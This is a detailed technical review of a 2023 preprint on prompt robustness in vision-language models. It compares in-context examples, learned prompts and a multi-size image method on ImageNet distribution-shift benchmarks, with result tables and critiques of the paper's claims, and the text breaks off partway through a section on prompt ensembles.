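# Jindong Gu's 2023 study of robust prompts for vision-language models

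## The question, the model and the test

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input. Many VLMs are built around a language model and answer in text, so a user can set them a new task by writing a prompt, with or without a few worked examples. In *Towards Robust Prompts on Vision-Language Models*, Gu, Beirami and colleagues (2023) asked which way of building a prompt keeps its accuracy when the images to classify differ from those used to build it. For example, a prompt built from ordinary photographs of ambulances might be needed to classify pencil sketches of ambulances, photographs with snow in them, or images of canoes.

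Gu and colleagues compared two existing approaches. In-context learning adds labelled examples to the model's input without any training. Prompt learning uses such examples to train a sequence of input vectors while keeping the model's weights fixed. They also proposed Robust-ProL, a version of prompt learning in which the model receives the test image at three sizes.

The paper, a preprint from April 2023, lists Jindong Gu and Philip Torr at the University of Oxford, and Ahmad Beirami, Xuezhi Wang, Alex Beutel and Yao Qin at Google Research, although Qin had taken up a post at the University of California, Santa Barbara that January. It seems never to have been published beyond the preprint. dblp's *Jindong Gu* page, current to February 2026, lists only the preprint. ML Anthology's *Qin, Yao* page lists 21 conference and workshop papers, the latest from 2026, but not this one. Qin's CV lists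 it as under review in 2023 with a different title, "Towards Robustness of In-Context Learning on Vision-language Models", but neither bibliography shows a published paper of that name.

### From a picture to a class name

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, each a vector that represents a piece of text, and estimates which piece comes next. To make it handle pictures, engineers add an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into more vectors. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built DeepMind's Flamingo, a prominent design of this kind, by freezing a trained image encoder and a trained language model and training only the parts in between. One of those parts condenses any image into 64 visual tokens. The others are new layers, inserted among the frozen ones, that let the language model use the visual tokens. Simpler designs place the image vectors in the input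 sequence, ahead of the text. Gu and colleagues group all these designs as "Flamingo-like".

A model like this produces free text, so classification needs a rule for getting from text to a class. Gu and colleagues divide the input into a context $C$ (the examples or the learned vectors), the test image $X^t$, and a query text $T^q$ such as "A photo of a". After encoding, these become the token sequences $C'$, $V^t$ and $W^q$. For a list of candidate labels $\mathcal{Y}$, the predicted label is

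$$Y^{t,p}(X^t) = \underset{Y_i \in \mathcal{Y}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(Y_i \mid C', V^t, W^q).$$

The experimenter appends each label in turn to the query text, records the log-likelihood that the language model assigns to the combined text, and chooses the label with the highest score.

The smallest test in the paper has eight classes: ambulance, bell pepper, fox squirrel, basketball, grasshopper, tarantula, centipede and accordion. For a photograph of a fox squirrel, the rule produces eight sequences, each made of "A photo of a" followed by one of the labels. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.02 as the next word, and "squirrel" a probability of 0.9 after "fox", the label has probability 0.018, a log-likelihood of about −4.0. If "grasshopper" has probability 0.001, a log-likelihood of about −6.9, and the other six labels score lower still,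 the answer is "fox squirrel". A higher probability for "squirrel" or "tree" as the next word would not change the answer, because neither is on the list.

Random guessing is correct 12.5% of the time with eight classes and about 3% with 32, the largest setting. MAGMA, the model in the study, correctly classifies 80.75% of ordinary photographs from the eight classes with no examples and no learned prompt. The paper labels this zero-shot baseline "unsupervised".

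The scoring rule multiplies in another probability below one for every extra token, so long names start at a disadvantage, and Gu and colleagues describe no correction for length. The fixed phrase also produces "a ambulance" and "a accordion", to which a model trained on ordinary English should assign a low probability whatever is in the picture. Prompt learning replaces the phrase with trained vectors, so any harm from the wording would affect the zero-shot and in-context results but not the learned prompts. The published numbers don't show whether there is such an effect or how large it is.

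### MAGMA

All the experiments use one model, MAGMA (spelled "MEGMA" in the paper), from the German company Aleph Alpha and Heidelberg University. Gu and colleagues write that they chose it because it was the only publicly accessible model of the frozen type at the time.

*MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with four components. The first is an image encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that matches pictures with captions but cannot write text. In the main version, called RN50x16, the encoder produces a 12 × 12 grid of features. The second component, a linear layer, turns the grid into 144 vectors of the width that the language model expects, and these go into the input like words. The third is the language model itself, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The fourth is a set of adapters, small modules placed between the parts of the language model. During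 MAGMA's own training, the language model's weights stayed fixed while the image encoder, the linear layer and the adapters learned to produce captions. In the prompting study, all four components are frozen.

The 2023 paper gives a different specification, with an encoder named "NF-RN50x16" and the 2.7-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo. Eichenberg and colleagues trained one variant with an NF-type encoder, but it supplied only two vectors per image and was not their final model.

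Other details in Gu and colleagues' paper suggest that they did use the CLIP encoder. They set the learned prompt to 1,024 vectors, which they say is close to the length of eight example images with their descriptions. At 144 vectors per image, eight images come to 1,152, which is roughly right, while at two per image they come to only 16. The paper also gives the pretraining image size as 384 pixels. A network of this type shrinks an image 32-fold along each side, which would produce a 12-by-12 grid, or 144 vectors. The language model is harder to identify. It could be a smaller unreleased version, or the paper could contain a mistake, and anyone who wanted to repeat the study would have to ask the researchers.

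Eichenberg and colleagues trained MAGMA on single images with single captions, and they report that it struggles to reason over several images at once. Flamingo's training data, by contrast, included web pages with up to five images in a sequence. An in-context prompt with eight example images plus the test image is very different from MAGMA's training data, so if in-context learning does badly here, the cause may be partly the model rather than the method.

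### Six sets of images

The examples for every prompt come from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in computer vision. The full collection has about 14 million images in 21,841 classes, according to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023). Gu and colleagues use the common 1,000-class version. They test the prompts on images from ImageNet and from five other sets that reuse ImageNet's class names but differ from it systematically. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

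ImageNet-V2 is the mildest variant. Its makers tried to reproduce the ImageNet test set as closely as they could with new photographs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that most ImageNet models still lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it. ImageNet-R covers 200 classes in "renditions" such as paintings and cartoons. ImageNet-S, usually called ImageNet-Sketch, contains black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-C contains ordinary photographs damaged by computer, for instance with blur, noise or artificial fog.

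ImageNet-A also has 200 classes and consists of unaltered photographs. Its makers downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites and kept those that a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, misclassified.

Gu and colleagues describe the images in ImageNet-C as "natural corrupted images", but such images are usually called synthetic. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. A gain on ImageNet-C is therefore useful, but it is weak evidence of robustness to sketches or unusual photographs.

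Only 86 classes appear in all six sets. Gu and colleagues drew 32 of them at random, and used the first 8, 16 or 24 for the smaller settings. Each prompt can use five labelled ImageNet photographs per class. This pool of examples, which they call the support set, holds 40 images in the smallest setting and 160 in the largest. They drew the classes and photographs once and used them for all methods, which makes the comparison between methods fair, but another draw could give different results.

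With so few classes, the task is much easier than normal ImageNet classification. A classifier with 1,000 options has to tell a fox squirrel from other small furry animals, but here it only has to tell one from a basketball or an accordion. This probably explains why accuracy doesn't drop on ImageNet-V2 as it usually does. Zero-shot MAGMA scores 82.92% there and 80.75% on ImageNet itself, and Gu and colleagues report no degradation for the other methods either. In effect, the study has four shifted test sets, and ImageNet-V2 is close to a copy of the original.

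### Two definitions of robustness

The classes in the support set are the base classes, $\mathcal{Y}$. Gu and colleagues define robustness on base classes as

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y^t \in \mathcal{Y}}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(Y^{t,p}(X'^t) = Y^t\right)\right],$$

where $X'^t$ is a test image from a shifted set and $Y^t$ its true label. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the formula is simply the share of shifted images that the model classifies correctly.

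Robustness on novel classes uses the same formula, but with a label set $\mathcal{Y}'$ that shares no classes with $\mathcal{Y}$. The prompt still comes from the original classes, such as ambulance and bell pepper, but the test images show eight other classes: cheeseburger, candle, monarch, goldfinch, hermit crab, banana, drake and canoe. Only these eight are candidate labels, so chance accuracy is again 12.5%, and the model never has to choose between an old class and a new one.

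Both definitions measure accuracy on shifted images, but many readers will take "robustness" to mean a small drop in accuracy from standard to shifted images. Taori and colleagues give an example in which these two measures rank models differently. One model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on shifted images, but they would call the first more robust because its accuracy fell by 5 points rather than 14.

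The same thing happens with MAGMA. The figures below are for the eight base classes. The first two columns come from Gu and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from those.

| Prompt | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80.75% | 62.87% | 17.88 | 78% |
| In-context, random examples | 41.75% | 27.97% | 13.78 | 67% |
| Prompt learning | 95.75% | 65.84% | 29.91 | 69% |

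Prompt learning has the best accuracy on ImageNet-A. Random examples lose the fewest points from ImageNet to ImageNet-A, mostly because their ImageNet accuracy was already low. The plain zero-shot prompt keeps the largest share of its ImageNet accuracy, a measure that *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) uses.

Taori and colleagues' remedy is effective robustness, $\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$, where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are a model's accuracies on the standard and shifted tests, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. They fitted $\beta$ to 78 standard ImageNet models. No such baseline exists for prompts on an eight-class subset, so readers can't calculate $\rho$ from the 2023 tables. The omission is a little surprising because Beutel and Qin also co-authored *Effective Robustness against Natural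 Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), which came out as a preprint two months earlier.

Accuracy on shifted images is still worth reporting, because a person choosing a prompt for sketches wants the one that gets the most sketches right. Taori and colleagues define relative robustness as the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with an intervention and the same model without it, and they want a useful intervention to show a gain on both measures. On ImageNet-A, prompt learning improves relative robustness by 2.97 points over zero-shot. This gain does not show that the learned prompt made MAGMA less sensitive to the change in images, because the same prompt raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 15 points.

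Results for novel classes are harder to interpret because the classes and the images change together. With prompt learning, MAGMA classifies 43.5% of novel-class images correctly in ordinary ImageNet and 40.99% in ImageNet-S, a loss of 2.5 points. Zero-shot, it gets 82.7% and 76.29%, a loss of more than six points. Prompt learning is more robust by this measure, although it is wrong more than half the time. Nearly all of its low accuracy comes from the new classes, since it already does poorly on ordinary photographs of them.

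## In-context examples and learned prompts compared

In-context learning and prompt learning both use the same support set to supply the context $C$ that precedes the test image. They differ in how they turn the set's photographs into context.

### Eight photographs before the test image

For in-context learning, Gu and colleagues put eight labelled photographs before the test image. The context is $C = (X_1, T_1, \ldots, X_8, T_8)$, where $X_k$ is a photograph and $T_k$ is a text that gives its class. The query text, "A photo of a", and the scoring rule stay the same.

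The simpler version draws the eight photographs at random from the support set. With eight classes and 40 photographs, a draw contains one photograph of the right class on average, and about 31% of draws contain none.

The other version, retrieval, chooses examples that resemble the test image. The image encoder computes features for the test image and for every photograph in the support set, and the eight closest matches become the examples. Each test image therefore gets its own prompt. The support set holds only five photographs per class, so at least three of the eight examples show a different class from the test image, and all eight do if the test image belongs to a novel class.

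### A prompt trained on 40 photographs

Prompt learning uses trained vectors in place of both the examples and the fixed phrase. There are 1,024 vectors before the image, $L^c$, and 64 after it, $L^q$, where "A photo of a" used to be. Gu and colleagues train them to maximise the likelihood of the sequence

$$P(L^c, V_i, L^q, Y_i),$$

where $V_i$ stands for the visual tokens of a training photograph and $Y_i$ for its class name. Only the class name consists of text to which a language model can assign a probability, so the objective presumably amounts to minimising

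$$-\sum_i \log P(Y_i \mid L^c, V_i, L^q).$$

Each training step takes a batch of 16 photographs, places the current vectors around each one, and computes the probability of the correct names. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors to raise that probability, with a learning rate of 1.0, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. Training makes 50 passes through the support set. With eight classes, the set has 40 photographs, so each pass takes three batches and training makes about 150 updates. The finished vectors are the same for every test image.

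Each vector has 2,560 numbers if the language model is GPT-Neo and 4,096 if it is GPT-J, so training sets between 2.8 and 4.5 million numbers, which is a large number to fit to 40 photographs. Gu and colleagues drew the starting values at random from a normal distribution so that no hand-written wording would bias the result.

### Accuracy on base and novel classes

The table gives percentage accuracy for the eight-class tests. The first figure in each cell is for base classes and the second is for novel classes.

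| Test images | Zero-shot | Random examples | Retrieved examples | Prompt learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.75 / 82.70 | 41.75 / 68.50 | 90.75 / 66.00 | 95.75 / 43.50 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 82.92 / 82.55 | 39.58 / 70.92 | 91.67 / 69.58 | 97.08 / 45.42 |
| ImageNet-R | 67.52 / 64.46 | 29.90 / 47.47 | 50.99 / 45.59 | 64.26 / 39.56 |
| ImageNet-C | 62.38 / 69.25 | 24.89 / 40.46 | 50.99 / 40.92 | 66.59 / 39.23 |
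| ImageNet-S | 72.30 / 76.29 | 38.70 / 64.19 | 48.77 / 61.23 | 71.32 / 40.99 |
| ImageNet-A | 62.87 / 53.12 | 27.97 / 36.77 | 58.66 / 41.29 | 65.84 / 20.65 |

For retrieved examples on the base classes of ImageNet-C, the paper reports 50.99% in this comparison but 54.87% in its main base-class table. The 50.99% is probably a copying error, since it is also the figure for ImageNet-R. The rankings are the same with either number.

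On base classes, prompt learning beats retrieved examples on all six sets. It scores 64.26% versus 50.99% on ImageNet-R and 71.32% versus 48.77% on sketches. The same ranking holds on every set when Gu and colleagues use 16 or 32 classes.

The ranking reverses on novel classes. Prompt learning classifies 40.99% of the sketches correctly, compared with 61.23% for retrieved examples, and it scores half as high as retrieved examples on ImageNet-A. The gap on ImageNet-C is under two points, which is too small to mean much because Gu and colleagues trained each prompt once and drew the classes once.

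### Compared with no examples at all

The paper's main base-class table has no zero-shot row. Only the novel-class table has one, and it makes both methods look weaker.

Retrieved examples raise accuracy by ten points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they reduce it compared with zero-shot on the base classes of all four strongly shifted sets, by 4 points on ImageNet-A and more than 23 on sketches. Prompt learning on 40 photographs raises accuracy by 15 points on images of the same kind. On the shifted sets, it does better than zero-shot on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A but worse on ImageNet-R and sketches, and it averages 67.0% over the four, compared with 66.3% for zero-shot.

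Accuracy also falls by 31 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-R with prompt learning and by 40 with retrieved examples, compared with 13 for zero-shot. Gu and colleagues write that prompt learning "performs robustly" on base classes, but this is true only in comparison with in-context learning.

On novel classes, all three methods score lower on all six sets than zero-shot MAGMA, which is given only the prompt "A photo of a". Prompt learning loses 25 to 39 points, and in-context examples lose 12 to 29.

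### Why retrieval fails on shifted images

Gu and colleagues attribute the base-class result to the number of examples each method can use. Retrieval shows the model eight photographs at a time, whereas prompt learning trains on the whole support set. They did not test this explanation separately, for instance by training a prompt on only eight photographs.

Other figures in the paper support the explanation only in part. Gu and colleagues trained a baseline linear classifier on MAGMA's image features, using the same support set. With eight classes, it scores 66.14% on ImageNet-R, well above retrieved examples, as expected if the advantage came from using all 40 photographs. With 32 classes, though, it scores 43.88%, barely above the 42.58% for retrieved examples and well below the 58.93% for prompt learning. The classifier also had all 160 photographs, so access to every example can't be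 the whole reason for prompt learning's lead.

I think poor matching is at least as likely to be the problem, because another baseline in the same table loses about as much accuracy as MAGMA without using a language model. It predicts a class from the labels of the eight nearest photographs, and its accuracy falls by 39 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-R and by 43 points from ImageNet to sketches. MAGMA, with retrieved examples in the prompt, loses 40 and 42 points. If the photographs nearest to a sketch of an ambulance mostly show accordions, most labels in the prompt are misleading, and more examples would not obviously help.

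### Why learned prompts fail on novel classes

To explain the novel-class result, Gu and colleagues suggest that the learned prompt overfits to the classes in the support set. In an appendix, they report that "no overfitting is observed", even after 100 passes and with different numbers of vectors. The two statements are compatible, because the appendix tracks only the loss during prompt training. Both training loss and test loss fall quickly to nearly zero, which suggests that the prompt works on new photographs of the classes it was trained for, but it could still fail on novel classes. To detect overfitting to the class set, Gu and colleagues would have had to measure accuracy on novel classes during training, and they report no such curve.

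The same trade-off appears in CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with those of each class name. *MMLoP* (2026) reports that, averaged over 11 datasets, zero-shot CLIP scores 69.34% on base classes and 74.22% on novel ones, while CoOp, an early prompt-learning method for CLIP, scores 82.69% and 63.22%. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this to two conflicting goals. The training loss pulls the prompt towards the base classes, while accuracy on novel classes benefits from staying close to the model's zero-shot behaviour. The paper proposes training one prompt for each goal and merging their text features.

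This trade-off can be avoided, however. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested prompt learners that, unlike the 2023 method, penalize moving away from a hand-written prompt. On PE-Core, a newer CLIP-style model, one of them reached 86.8% on novel classes, compared with a zero-shot score of 85.8%.

Its small class set may also have made things worse. On ImageNet alone, *MMLoP* reports CoOp scoring only 0.26 points below zero-shot CLIP on novel classes, whereas MAGMA's learned prompt loses 39. The CLIP tests usually train the prompt on half of a dataset's classes (500 for ImageNet), with 16 photographs of each. A prompt that has to work for 500 classes has less room to specialise than one that has to work for eight. The models and methods differ too, so this is only a guess, but it would be easy to check.

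The random starting point may be another cause. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) identifies two changes that make learned prompts competitive for detecting objects from a few examples, one of which is a starting point that preserves meaning. It also reports a failure much like MAGMA's. A learned prompt helped a robot-control model on tasks the model could barely do, but overrode good behaviour on a task it could already perform.

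### In-context examples in newer models

MAGMA dates from 2021 and learned from single images, but tests on newer models suggest that neither fact explains its poor results with eight examples.

In *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026), Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues tested three open models on five candidate classes at a time, with and without one labelled image of each class. On six standard datasets, the examples lowered InternVL3's average accuracy from 90.7% to 72.2% and Qwen3-VL's from 95.1% to 84.9%. On six less familiar datasets, which include Lego bricks, yoga poses and Egyptian hieroglyphs, the examples raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 57.0% to 76.9% but did not improve InternVL3's.

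Putting all the examples in one prompt lowered accuracy, even though the examples contained enough information. When the researchers showed InternVL3 one example at a time and asked whether it belonged to the same class as the test image, accuracy on the standard datasets returned to 90.9%.

Retrieving examples that resemble the test image can also work well. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that such examples gave most models large gains over zero-shot, while random examples gave small, unreliable gains. Wounds are a specialised subject, and the models did poorly on them without examples, so the examples had more to add than they do for a photograph of a common object such as a basketball.

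### Copying the last label

In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Rostami (2026) studied how examples harm performance. The study covers 11 open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters and three tasks with four classes each: simple geometric shapes, everyday photographs from the CIFAR collection, and items of clothing. Rostami varied the number of examples, mostly from 0 to 16, and labelled them with the correct class names, shuffled class names, or arbitrary words. A model can do well with arbitrary words only if it learns their meaning from the examples.

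On the everyday photographs, accuracy fell in eight of the 11 models as they were given more correctly labelled examples. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 94% with no examples to 43% with one, and in 83% of cases it answered with that example's label. Its answers were still valid class names, so answer format didn't cause the fall. Size didn't predict which models would fail. Llama-3.2-11B fell from 84% to 24%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96% and also learned the arbitrary words.

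With random in-context examples, MAGMA scores 41.75% on the base classes of ImageNet but 68.5% on novel ones, a gap that Gu and colleagues left for future work. Copying labels from the examples would explain it, though nobody measured whether MAGMA does this. In the base-class test, the example labels are also candidate answers, and a random one is usually wrong. In the novel-class test, they are not candidates, so MAGMA cannot choose them. Copying would also explain why retrieved examples lose most of their advantage over random ones on novel classes, where there is no correct label to copy.

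Rostami also tested four commercial models on the CIFAR photographs with up to eight examples. Accuracy stayed steady for Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% with no examples to 12% with four, below the 25% expected from guessing, and then partly recovered. All four models learned the arbitrary words, reaching 50% to 89% accuracy with eight examples.

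The fall in Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be noise, but it comes from a single run with at most 40 test images. Answer format may also have affected the results, because these models tend to answer at length and Rostami added a strict one-word instruction only for the arbitrary-word test. Both Claude models are now older releases.

The weakness seems to lie in how some models combine images with text. Rostami added a small trainable module to Qwen2-VL-2B. After training on the shapes task, accuracy with 16 examples and arbitrary labels rose from 39% to 91% when the module was where visual tokens enter the language model, but fell to 8% when it was in the last layers. This supports the suspicion that MAGMA's results reflect its training as well as the method.

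### When examples help

Wang, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They tested models on images that contradict what the models have learned to expect, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, models often answer "2". The researchers built five tasks of this kind, on counting, colour, shape, direction and position, and paired the edited images with ordinary ones. They balanced the answers among the examples so that a model could not gain by repeating the most common one.

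With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, gained 27.2 points on the edited images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited images. Examples did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 simple shapes, which suggests that examples mainly bring out abilities a model already has.

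This conflicts less with Rostami's results than it seems to, because examples can lead a model to change its first guess. Changing the guess helps with a three-legged peacock, where the first guess is wrong, but lowers accuracy on an ordinary photograph of a cat, where it is right. Most of Rostami's open models are also much smaller than the ones that gained most from examples.

The important difference for Gu's 2023 question is where the examples come from. MAGMA received only ordinary photographs as examples before classifying a sketch. Wang, Wu and colleagues drew theirs from the same task as the test images and included edited images where possible. Their October study therefore shows that examples of unusual images can help with other unusual images, but it doesn't show robustness to distribution shift.

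*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the 2023 set-up by taking examples from one dataset of questions about images and test questions from another. With two older open models, retrieved examples beat random ones when the examples and test questions came from the same dataset, but did worse when they came from different datasets. Newer models gave mixed results, and most scores with examples were lower than zero-shot scores. None of these later studies of in-context examples trains a prompt on the same support set, so the direct comparison between the two methods still depends on MAGMA.

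## Showing the model the image at three sizes

The prompt that Gu and colleagues trained on eight classes worked well for those classes and badly for new ones. Their remedy, Robust-ProL, keeps the training procedure but gives MAGMA the same image three times, at 224, 299 and 384 pixels, with learned vectors between the copies.

### The new input

As with plain prompt learning, training in effect raises the probability of the class name $Y_i$ given everything before it. For Robust-ProL, Gu and colleagues' objective amounts to raising

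$$P(Y_i \mid V_i^{224}, L_1, V_i^{299}, L_2, V_i^{384}, L^q),$$

where $V_i^{224}$, $V_i^{299}$ and $V_i^{384}$ are one photograph's visual tokens at the three sizes. $L_1$ and $L_2$ hold 512 learned vectors each, which together match the 1,024 of plain prompt learning. The 64 vectors in $L^q$ stay where they were, just before the class name.

To classify a sketch of an ambulance, MAGMA therefore processes the sketch at 224 pixels, 512 learned vectors, the sketch at 299 pixels, another 512 vectors, the sketch at 384 pixels, the last 64 vectors, and then each candidate label in turn. The scoring rule is unchanged. MAGMA's CLIP encoder shrinks images 32-fold along each side, so the three copies produce about 49, 81 and 144 visual tokens. Each token of the smallest copy covers a larger share of the picture, so that copy gives a coarser description.

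The idea comes from work on image classifiers by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who found that networks that extract features at several scales cope better with damaged images. Gu and colleagues suggest that showing an image at several sizes captures different features, which makes it harder for the prompt to overfit to accidental patterns in the support set. The analogy is loose, because a multi-scale network learns to combine scales as it trains all its weights, while MAGMA's weights stay frozen and its own training used only the 384-pixel size.

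### Results against plain prompt learning and zero-shot

The table gives Robust-ProL's accuracy in the eight-class tests and its difference, in percentage points, from the two simpler prompts. The first figure in each cell is for base classes and the second for novel classes.

| Test images | Robust-ProL (%) | Against prompt learning | Against zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 97.75 / 73.25 | +2.00 / +29.75 | +17.00 / −9.45 |
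| ImageNet-V2 | 98.75 / 71.25 | +1.67 / +25.83 | +15.83 / −11.30 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.55 / 64.27 | +10.29 / +24.71 | +7.03 / −0.19 |
| ImageNet-C | 72.61 / 60.28 | +6.02 / +21.05 | +10.23 / −8.97 |
| ImageNet-S | 84.56 / 64.94 | +13.24 / +23.95 | +12.26 / −11.35 |
| ImageNet-A | 68.81 / 53.76 | +2.97 / +33.11 | +5.94 / +0.64 |

Robust-ProL improves on plain prompt learning everywhere. On base classes, accuracy rises from 64.26% to 74.55% on ImageNet-R and from 71.32% to 84.56% on sketches. The gains are much larger on novel classes. For example, accuracy rises from 39.56% to 64.27% on ImageNet-R and from 20.65% to 53.76% on ImageNet-A. Robust-ProL also beats zero-shot MAGMA on the base classes of every set, which plain prompt learning did not do.

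The paper also states that Robust-ProL "outperforms all other methods on both base classes and novel ones", but its own table contradicts this. On novel classes, zero-shot MAGMA scores about 9 to 11 points higher on four of the six sets. The other two, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, are practically ties, with MAGMA slightly ahead on one. The paper elsewhere calls the results "comparable" to zero-shot on most shifted sets, but that is true of only two of the five. Robust-ProL recovers most of the accuracy that prompt learning lost on novel classes, but someone who only needs to classify novel classes would usually do better with the prompt "A photo of a" and no training.

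### A classifier with 10,306 photographs

Gu and colleagues also trained their baseline linear classifier on every ImageNet photograph of the target classes instead of only the support set. They report a total of 10,306 images, compared with 40 for Robust-ProL. The 10,306 must cover all eight classes, since ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training photographs per class.

With eight classes, the classifier and Robust-ProL perform similarly. The classifier scores higher on ImageNet (99.50% versus 97.75%), ImageNet-R (77.43% versus 74.55%) and ImageNet-C, while Robust-ProL scores higher on ImageNet-V2, sketches (84.56% versus 83.58%) and ImageNet-A. Across the four strongly shifted sets and the 8-, 16- and 32-class settings, Robust-ProL does better in seven of 12 comparisons, mostly by less than three points.

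The prompt's accuracy is impressive for only 40 training photographs, but the language model had already learned what the class names mean, so zero-shot MAGMA classifies 72.30% of the sketches correctly. A linear classifier has to learn each class from labelled images, and it reaches only 64.22% with the same photographs.

### Variants of CoOp and CoCoOp

Two methods for CLIP were the obvious competitors. CoOp, short for Context Optimization, replaces the hand-written words before each class name with learned vectors $p_1, \ldots, p_M$. In the notation of Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, the text for class $y$ becomes

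$$t(y) = [p_1, \ldots, p_M, e_y],$$

where $e_y$ represents the class name. Training on labelled images adjusts the vectors, and every image then gets the same ones. CoCoOp adds a small network that adjusts the vectors to the features of each image. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gram-Anchored Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models via Second-Order Statistics*, explain, this improves accuracy on unseen classes because a fixed prompt tends to overfit the classes it was optimised on.

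Gu and colleagues built a variant of each for MAGMA, called Man-ProL and Co-ProL, but hardly describe either. "Man" may stand for "manual", which would mean part of the prompt was hand-written text.

On novel classes, Robust-ProL leads the better variant by 6 to 18 points with eight classes and by 11 to 14 with 16. The paper also concludes that adapting the prompt to each image is not robust, because Co-ProL does worse than Man-ProL on shifted images of novel classes. Co-ProL does do worse with eight classes, but with 16 it beats Man-ProL on all six sets.

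The appendix names only eight novel classes for the 16-class test. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so eight classes would give 400 photographs and 16 would give 800. Two of the reported scores, 32.13% and 46.13%, are possible with 800 photographs but not with 400, so the test probably did use 16 novel classes, eight of which the paper doesn't name.

On base classes, Robust-ProL does not consistently outperform the CoOp variant. With eight classes, the CoOp variant scores higher on four of the six datasets, ties on ImageNet-V2 and scores lower on ImageNet-A. With 16, Robust-ProL scores higher on all six, by almost 11 points on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. With 32, each scores higher on three. The appendix nevertheless describes the methods as performing "similarly" in all settings. The CoOp and CoCoOp variants have identical scores on ImageNet-A with eight classes (67.57%) and with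 16 (49.13%), so one row may contain copied numbers.

The eight-class result affects how the headline gains should be interpreted. Over the four strongly shifted sets, plain prompt learning averages 67.0% on base classes, Robust-ProL 75.1% and the CoOp variant 76.1%. The CoOp variant, modelled on a 2022 method, was therefore enough to get the whole improvement on base classes. Robust-ProL's advantage in this setting is its accuracy on novel classes.

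### Do the different sizes matter?

Robust-ProL gives MAGMA three copies of the image at different sizes, while plain prompt learning gives it only one. To separate the effect of size from that of repetition, Gu and colleagues trained a version with three copies of the same size. With eight base classes, three copies at 384 pixels average 73.0% on the four strongly shifted sets, compared with 67.0% for plain prompt learning and 75.1% for Robust-ProL. Repetition alone therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gain. Three copies at 299 pixels average only 64.4%, less than a single copy at 384.

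An appendix extends the test to more classes. Each cell below shows the accuracy with one size repeated, apparently 384 pixels, and then the accuracy with three sizes.

| Test images | 8 classes | 16 classes | 32 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 97.22 / 97.75 | 95.92 / 95.88 | 95.25 / 91.69 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 95.02 / 98.75 | 94.97 / 95.63 | 90.25 / 91.88 |
| ImageNet-R | 70.59 / 74.55 | 71.82 / 74.36 | 70.06 / 65.33 |
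| ImageNet-C | 70.26 / 72.61 | 68.27 / 68.58 | 66.34 / 58.42 |
| ImageNet-S | 83.16 / 84.56 | 77.30 / 83.68 | 78.14 / 75.23 |
| ImageNet-A | 67.82 / 68.81 | 60.73 / 59.78 | 65.84 / 42.60 |

Showing the image at three sizes scores higher than repeating one size on all six datasets with eight classes and on four with 16, but on only one with 32. The 65.84% for ImageNet-A with 32 classes is suspicious because it exactly matches plain prompt learning's score with eight classes and would mean that MAGMA did better with 32 classes than with 16. Even without that number, repeating one size scores higher on four of the other five datasets with 32 classes, by up to eight points. The evidence that different sizes help on base classes therefore comes mainly from the eight-class test.

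There is no such evidence for novel classes, where Robust-ProL gains most. The main text refers readers to the appendix for the single-size results, but the appendix repeats the test on base classes only.

The order of the input might also explain the gain. MAGMA's language model processes tokens from left to right, so each position can use only what came before it. In plain prompt learning, the 1,024 context vectors come before the image, so the model processes them the same way for every image. In Robust-ProL, all of them follow at least one copy of the image, so their effect can depend on its content, a little like the adjustable prompt in CoCoOp. The single-size version has the same order, so its gain may not come from repetition either. Putting one copy of the image before the 1,024 vectors and another after them, both at 384 pixels, would help to separate these explanations, but the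 paper includes no test that varies the order.

### Three prompts instead of three sizes

Combining several models often improves accuracy because their mistakes partly cancel out. Gu and colleagues therefore compared Robust-ProL with two ensembles, each made of three separately trained prompts. In one, all three prompts used 384-pixel images but different random seeds. In the other, each prompt used a different image size. Both ensembles chose a class by averaging the three prompts' losses.

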